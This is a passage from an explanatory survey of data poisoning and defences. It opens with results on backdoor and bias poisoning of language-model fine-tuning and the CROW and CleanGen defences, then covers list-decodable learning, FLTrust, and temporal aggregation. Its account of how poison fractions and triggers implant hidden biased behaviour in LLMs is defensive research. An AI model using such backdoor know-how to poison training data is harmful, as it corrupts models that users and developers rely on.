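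Here too, one half has no special importance. VPI was as effective with 5% poison as with 100%. SFT had almost no effect until all the data were poisoned, and the same jump occurred in a larger model with 13 billion parameters, from 0.13 at 50% to 0.44 at 100%. Das and colleagues conclude that more poison generally makes these attacks more effective, but this describes CBA much better than VPI or EmbedX. (In Clarke and colleagues' experiment with number lists, a fully poisoned dataset had almost no effect. The poison there never showed the unwanted behaviour directly, whereas here it consists of biased answers on the subject.)

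An ordinary benchmark would not reveal most of these backdoors. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects, the original model got 46% right. The poisoned models scored between 40% and 46%, except for some trained with DPO, which fell as low as 19%.

Das and colleagues tested two defences that a user could apply to the finished model. CROW fine-tunes it so that its internal activations change more consistently from one layer to the next, on the theory that triggers cause unusual jumps. CROW removed the bias from the fully poisoned SFT models, lowering their average score from 0.42 to 0.11. With VPI, however, it helped only when 5% of the data were poisoned. When all the data were poisoned, the score rose from 0.39 to 0.46.

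CROW also made the models less capable. After CROW, negatively biased VPI models averaged about 40% on MMLU, and SFT models averaged about 32%. This loss hardly depended on how much of the fine-tuning data was poisoned.

The other defence, CleanGen, runs a second model alongside the suspect one. When the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the second model does, CleanGen replaces that token with the second model's choice. This lowered the scores of all the negatively biased models to between 0.11 and 0.19, even with fully poisoned data, and their MMLU results stayed at 44% to 47%.

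The user has to keep two models in memory, which Das and colleagues say doubles the computational overhead. The second model must also be free of the backdoor. In these tests it was the original Llama model, which the researchers knew to be clean. A user with a trusted model that good could often use it instead of the suspect one.

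## What can still be learned when most of the data are bad?

When half or more of the data are poisoned, a defender cannot tell from the data alone which part is genuine. The defender can still narrow the possibilities to a short list, or use information that the attacker can't easily fake, such as a few trusted samples or the dates samples arrived. This information replaces the assumption that poisoned data are a minority, but it can also be wrong.

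### A list of possible answers

Suppose 1,000 weighings of one object form five equal clusters, near 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 grams. The defender knows only that at least 200 readings are genuine and that genuine readings lie close together. Any of the five clusters could be the genuine one, so the defender can't safely choose one, but a list of all five centres must contain a good estimate of the weight. The list can't get much longer, because 1,000 readings can't include a sixth separate cluster of 200, and a smaller cluster could not hold all the genuine readings.

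This approach is called list-decodable learning. Balcan and colleagues introduced it in 2008, and in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant made it work for data with many dimensions. They call the clean share of the data α, so α = 1 − ε, and prove that a list of about 1/α candidates is enough.

With many dimensions, an attacker can fill the space between clusters with poison, so the defender can't simply look for gaps. Charikar and colleagues' method works roughly as follows:

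1. Give every sample its own estimate of the answer, and fit each estimate to its sample as closely as possible while keeping all of them inside one small ellipsoid.
2. Remove the samples that stretch the ellipsoid most, and fit again. Poison can affect the clean samples' estimates only by changing the ellipsoid's shape, and poison that changes it much stands out.
3. Sort the estimates into clusters and repeat the process within each cluster.
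4. Return one candidate for each cluster that remains.

If the clean data have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the best candidate for the mean has an error of at most order σ√(log(2/α)/α) in any number of dimensions. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) gives order σ/√α as the smallest possible error for a list of this length. Ignoring constants, this smallest error is 2.2σ when 20% of the data are clean and 10σ when 1% are.

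The error is this large because the possible clean subsets can overlap, so a dataset can contain far more than 1/α of them. Suppose each sample has 100 independent coordinates, each of which is 2.24 with probability 20% and 0 otherwise. The samples whose first coordinate is 2.24 make up 20% of the data and have a variance below 1 in every direction, so they could be the clean ones. The same is true for every other coordinate, which gives 100 possible clean subsets whose means are all about 2.5 apart. No single candidate can be within 1.2 of two of these means, so any list with fewer than 100 candidates misses at least one mean by 1.2 or more.

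A defender who knows that the clean data are Gaussian can rule out most of the subsets that could otherwise pass for the clean data. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017) shows that the error then falls to the order of σ√log(1/α), where α is the fraction of data that are clean. This expression is about 1.3σ when 20% of the data are clean and 2.1σ when 1% are. A longer list of candidate means can reduce the error further. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) shows that an error of δ standard deviations requires a list of at most exp(C log²(1/α)/δ²) candidates, for some constant C. Halving the error raises this limit to its fourth power.

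These results are mostly about estimating means. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering* (2020) gives the first practical algorithm with near-optimal guarantees for data with bounded variance. The algorithm extends the spectral filter by keeping several candidate subsets of the data instead of one. Much less is available for classifiers. Charikar and colleagues point out that their general bound is essentially useless for a standard linear classifier, because a model that ignores its input already meets it.

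The defender also still needs an upper limit on the share of bad data, although that limit can now be 80% or 99%. If only 100 of the 1,000 readings are genuine and the defender expects at least 200, the method may discard the genuine cluster as too small.

### Choosing from the list with trusted samples

A defender can use a few trusted samples to identify the right candidate. In the weighing example, one reading known to be genuine is enough because the clusters don't overlap. In general, Charikar and colleagues expect that a defender needs on the order of log m trusted samples to choose among m candidates, so going from 8 candidates to 64 would only double the number. They call the combination of a small trusted set and a large untrusted one the semi-verified model.

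The defender could instead ignore the untrusted data and average the trusted samples. In one dimension this usually works better, since the average of ten samples is typically off by 0.32σ. But in 400 dimensions the average is off by about σ√(400/10), or 6.3σ, while the best candidate on the list is off by roughly 2.2σ at α = 20%. So the untrusted data are most useful when there are many dimensions and few trusted samples.

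Charikar and colleagues also show how a defender with no trusted samples can use a method that needs k of them to produce a list of candidate answers. The defender draws random groups of k samples from the untrusted data and runs the method on each group. A group is entirely clean with probability αᵏ, which is one in 125 for three samples at α = 20%. A list of a few hundred answers therefore very probably includes one based only on clean samples.

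The trusted samples must come from the same distribution as the clean data. If someone took the trusted reading on a scale that shows 20 grams too much, the defender will confidently pick the wrong cluster.

### A server with its own data

In federated learning, Krum and the median compare clients with each other, so they need an honest majority. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, compare each client with the server instead. The server keeps a small clean dataset, the root dataset, and trains on it in every round just as a client would. It then combines the updates as follows:

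1. Compute the cosine of the angle between each client's update and the server's own. This is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if they point in opposing directions.
2. Use this number as the client's trust score, but replace negative scores with 0.
3. Rescale every client's update to the length of the server's update.
4. Average the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

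An update at 60 degrees to the server's scores 0.5, and one that points the opposite way scores 0. An attacker gains nothing by making an update a hundred times longer, because step 3 undoes the lengthening. The server doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious.

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on handwritten digits with 100 clients whose data differed, and a root dataset of 100 images. With up to 90% of the clients malicious, its error rate was close to the 4% that plain averaging had without an attack. Krum's error reached 90% when 10% of the clients were malicious, and the median's exceeded 85% when 40% were. A model trained on the root dataset alone had an error of 21%, so the clients' data still helped a great deal.

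FLTrust performed less well on all six datasets when the attacker designed updates specifically to defeat it. It then withstood roughly 40% to 60% malicious clients, depending on the dataset. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) describes a later attack whose updates continue to receive high trust scores, so their effect builds up from round to round.

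Cao and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for any number of malicious clients. It applies only to models with a strongly convex loss, which excludes neural networks. The remaining error is roughly proportional to √(d/s), where d is the number of parameters and s is the size of the root dataset. With 10,000 parameters and 100 root samples, this factor is 10. The guarantee doesn't improve when more clients are honest, so it mainly describes what the server could learn from its own data.

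Backdoors are a harder case because an update can be useful for the ordinary task and still carry a backdoor. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) trained the last layer of a sketch-recognition network, using ten clients and a root dataset of 1,000 sketches. FLTrust reduced the attack success rate from 21.9% to 1.8% with 30% malicious clients, and from 31.3% to 4.0% with 50%. It gave no protection when all the clients were malicious. The weights in step 4 add up to 1, so if no honest clients take part, the malicious ones share all the influence, however low their scores.

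The root dataset also has to resemble the clients' data. To test this, Cao and colleagues drew part of it from a single class and measured the error rate when 20% of clients were malicious and used the attack designed against FLTrust.

| Share of root dataset from one class | Handwritten digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 6% | 14% | 20% |
| 40% | 8% | 16% | 27% |
| 60% | 13% | 90% | 68% |
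| 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

On CIFAR-10, the most biased root dataset in the table caused an error of 90%, the same as random guessing among ten classes, even without an attack. *XFED* (2026) finds that, on a dataset of shopping records, a biased root dataset lowers ordinary accuracy and makes attacks more effective.

The clean data could easily be biased in practice. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on its phone keyboard to create clean data. Employees of one company probably don't write like the keyboard's users in general, and FLTrust would give less weight to honest clients who write differently from those employees.

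### Filters with a few clean samples

A backdoor filter that compares two groups within a class removes the clean group if poison is the majority. A clean sample from that class can show which group is genuine. SCAn, described earlier, uses trusted data to learn how samples vary. The method in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2023) instead uses trusted data as a point of reference, and needs as little as one clean sample per class.

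Their filter relies on activation gradients. A sample's activation gradient describes how the network's score for the sample's label would change if the outputs of a particular layer changed slightly. A backdoored network gives poisoned and clean images in the target class similar activations, but it gets there from very different images, so the gradients point in different directions. The filter works as follows:

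1. Train a network on the untrusted data and compute every sample's activation gradient.
2. For each class, measure how widely the gradients' directions spread, starting from the direction of the clean reference sample.
3. Flag any class whose spread is far above the median spread for all classes.
4. In a flagged class, find the sample whose direction is farthest from the reference, and remove all samples that point almost the same way as it does.
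5. Repeat step 4 until no samples remain, then go back to the round at which the distribution of directions had settled, and keep the samples that were left at that point.

Yuan and colleagues report that the filter detects poison better than existing activation-based filters. In their main tests, they used ten clean images per class and, for most attacks, poisoned 10% of the dataset. If an attack has a single target class, poisoning 10% is enough for poisoned images to outnumber clean ones in that class, in both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

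The filter can work even when most of the data in a class are poisoned, but step 3 requires most classes to be clean. If an attacker poisons most classes, the median describes a poisoned class, and the poisoned classes may not look unusual.

### When the trusted data are poisoned

Zeng and colleagues tested four other defences that depend on trusted data, besides the traffic-sign repair that eight bad images ruined. The table shows how well each worked with a clean trusted set and with a slightly poisoned one.

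| Defence | Result measured | Clean trusted set | Poisoned trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of poisoned images | Share of poison found | 99.95% | 3.11% (1 of 100 bad) |
| Detector of backdoored models | Chance of ranking a backdoored model above a clean one | 99.9% | 62.8% (10 of 1,000 bad) |
| Backdoor removal by reconstructing the trigger | Attack success rate | 18.8% | 62.7% (30 of 1,000 bad) |
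| Training that gives doubtful labels less weight | Accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% (20 of 100 bad) |

A single bad image made the first detector perform far worse than random removal, which would have found 50% of the poison. The last defence was much less sensitive. Even with 20 wrong labels among its 100 trusted images, it did better than training without a defence, which reached 70%.

Picking the trusted set at random from the untrusted data is risky. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, a random set of 100 samples has a 63% chance of containing at least one poisoned sample. Inspecting the samples by hand helps only against some attacks. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, people noticed most wrong labels but did little better than chance at spotting images that an attacker had altered slightly without changing the label.

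Cao and colleagues recommend that a company produce its own root dataset, which is practical when 100 samples are enough. This keeps out poisoned data from the web, but an insider could still tamper with the dataset.

### Attackers who cannot see the inputs

A defender without trusted data can sometimes still find the right answer if the attacker has less information. In *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020) study linear regression in which an attacker adds errors of any size to most of the outputs but must choose them without seeing the inputs.

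Take the simplest case, with one input x, one output y = βx + η, and an unknown slope β. The error η is close to zero for clean samples and arbitrary for the rest. Dividing by x gives

y/x = β + η/x.

If x is positive or negative with equal probability and η doesn't depend on x, a bad sample's ratio is equally likely to fall above or below β. Suppose 900 of 1,000 samples are bad. About 450 of their ratios fall on each side of β, typically give or take 15, while the 100 clean ratios cluster around β. The median of all 1,000 ratios then almost always falls within the clean cluster.

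The clean samples only have to outnumber the chance imbalance between the two sides. With n samples the imbalance is of order √n and there are αn clean samples, so the defender needs n to be well above 1/α². For d inputs, d'Orsi and colleagues prove that Huber regression needs on the order of d/α² samples and has an error of order

√(d/(α²n)),

where the errors on clean samples are at most 1. Leaving out the constant, ten inputs with 10% clean data need 100,000 samples for an error of 0.1. With 1% clean data they need ten million. The clean share can even shrink towards zero as the dataset grows, as long as α²n grows faster than d. *Consistent Estimation for PCA and Sparse Regression with Oblivious Outliers* (2021) extends this kind of result to finding the main directions of variation in data and to regression in which only a few inputs matter.

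If the attacker can see the inputs, the one-half limit applies again. The attacker can choose a false slope β′ and set each bad output to β′x, so that the bad samples fit it perfectly. The method also assumes that the attacker does not change the inputs. When Jagielski and colleagues let the attacker choose the inputs too, Huber regression did worse than no defence.

Errors from a faulty sensor, or from a recording system that corrupts values at random, are plausibly independent of the inputs. Someone who writes a poisoned web page or uploads a mislabelled photo chooses both the input and the output, so the assumption of independence fails for most deliberate poisoning.

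### Attackers who can only shift the data

A defender may need a clean majority even when the attacker is restricted. In mean-shift contamination, which extends Efron's model to many dimensions, the attacker can choose where each bad sample is centred, but every sample has noise from the same Gaussian distribution. If half of the samples share a false centre, the defender can't tell it from the true one.

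When less than half of the data are poisoned, however, the defender can do much better against mean-shift contamination than against arbitrary poison. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) gives a fast algorithm that can reach any accuracy with enough data, which is impossible under Huber contamination. With unlimited data, the defender could undo the blur and recover the distribution of the centres, where the true mean would be the single point with more than half of the weight.

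Higher accuracy takes an enormous amount of data, though. To reach an error of δ, the algorithm needs about d/δ² samples plus a number that grows like 2^(1/δ²), up to constants in the exponent. Halving δ raises this second number to its fourth power. Wang and colleagues give the best possible rate in one dimension. Leaving out constants, that rate gives an error at 10% contamination of 0.042 standard deviations with 10,000 samples and still 0.031 with a million.

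Contamination can come close to one half, but *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* proves that the error goes to zero only if the number of bad samples among n samples falls below n/2 by a margin that grows faster than √n. For 10,000 samples, √n is 100, so 4,950 bad samples, only 50 short of half, would be too many.

The assumption fails if someone can alter values after measurement. Wang and colleagues point out that an analyst who receives only the finished data cannot rule this out.

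### Sources with different error rates

Most datasets combine sources of different quality, and a defender may know which are cleaner. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, suppose that each sample has its own known probability of being bad. Estimation is impossible if every sample's probability is one half or more, but it can still be possible when the average probability is far above one half.

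For data that lie within a distance r of a known point, they prove that the best possible error is of order

r√(1/N(t) + t²),

where N(t) is the number of samples whose probability of being bad is at most t, and the defender chooses t to make the result as small as possible. The defender can reach this error by averaging the samples up to the threshold t and discarding the rest. A higher threshold reduces random error because it keeps more samples, but it also lets in more poison.

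Suppose a company has 100 samples it has verified, 10,000 from a supplier with a 3% error rate, and a million from the web, 60% of which are bad. About 59% of the whole dataset is then bad.

| Samples used | Number | Order of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Verified only | 100 | 0.10r |
| Verified and supplier | 10,100 | 0.03r |
| All | 1,010,100 | 0.60r |

The company should use the supplier's data and ignore the web data, even though there is a hundred times as much of it. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove similar results for Gaussian data and for linear regression, using a robust estimator instead of a plain average. With many dimensions, their upper and lower bounds don't match, so the noisier samples might still be of some use. The semi-verified model is a special case in which a few samples have zero probability of being bad and many have a probability close to one.

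The defender needs to know the rates only to within a constant factor. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest that past performance can often provide upper bounds on them, which is reasonable for instruments and for workers who make honest mistakes. But an attacker can supply good data until a source's estimated rate is low and then start poisoning, or can take over a source whose estimated rate is already low, for example by buying an expired domain.

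In the model, each sample is also corrupted independently. A 3% rate may instead mean there is a 3% chance that someone has taken over the entire source. If that happens, about 99% of the samples the company uses are bad, and the calculated error of 0.03r no longer applies.

### Limits on when poison can arrive

Someone who can post 1,000 fake reviews can often post a million with little more effort, but they can't backdate them. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) therefore limit the time an attacker has rather than the number of poisoned samples. They measure an attack by its earliness, how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration, the time between its first and last poisoned samples.

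Temporal aggregation is a defence that resembles Deep Partition Aggregation but splits the data by date. In its simplest form, the defender trains one model on each month's data, and the latest k models vote. An attack that lasts three months can corrupt at most three models, however much poison it adds. If each model instead uses the latest n months of data, an attack lasting τ months can affect up to τ + n − 1 models.

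As in Deep Partition Aggregation, the winner's lead determines how many models can be corrupted without changing the answer. If 15 of 24 monthly models assign a headline to politics and 5 to travel, no attack that lasted four months or less could have changed the answer.

Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published between 2012 and 2017, about 2,700 a month. Someone who added a million false headlines in one month would supply about 94% of the data behind the 24 latest monthly models, but would control only one of the 24 votes. For a sizable share of the test headlines, the vote guaranteed the answer against attacks that began no more than 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted no more than 6 to 9 months.

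This method works well for news because topics change quickly. A model trained on only the latest month put 54.1% of headlines into the right one of 41 categories, compared with 53.2% for a model trained on the latest 12 months, so splitting the data by month lost little accuracy. The travel section changed less, and accuracy there rose from 52% with one month of data to 62% with twelve. Monthly models would lose more accuracy on tasks like that.

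The guarantee requires that attackers cannot backdate their samples. A news site sets its own publication dates, but on much of the web the person who writes a page also sets its date. Lists of web addresses have a similar weakness, because a new image on an expired domain can get an old date. Defenders can avoid both problems by dating each sample from when they first downloaded it. Wang and Feizi suggest this for data that a developer collects continuously, but it doesn't help with a dataset downloaded all at once, since every sample then has the same date.

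An attacker can also get around the time limit by adding a few poisoned samples every month for two years. This could affect all 24 models, even if those samples make up a tiny share of the data. Wang and Feizi point out that a defender can limit both time and quantity, because voting by models trained on short periods also gives a guarantee against a small number of poisoned samples.
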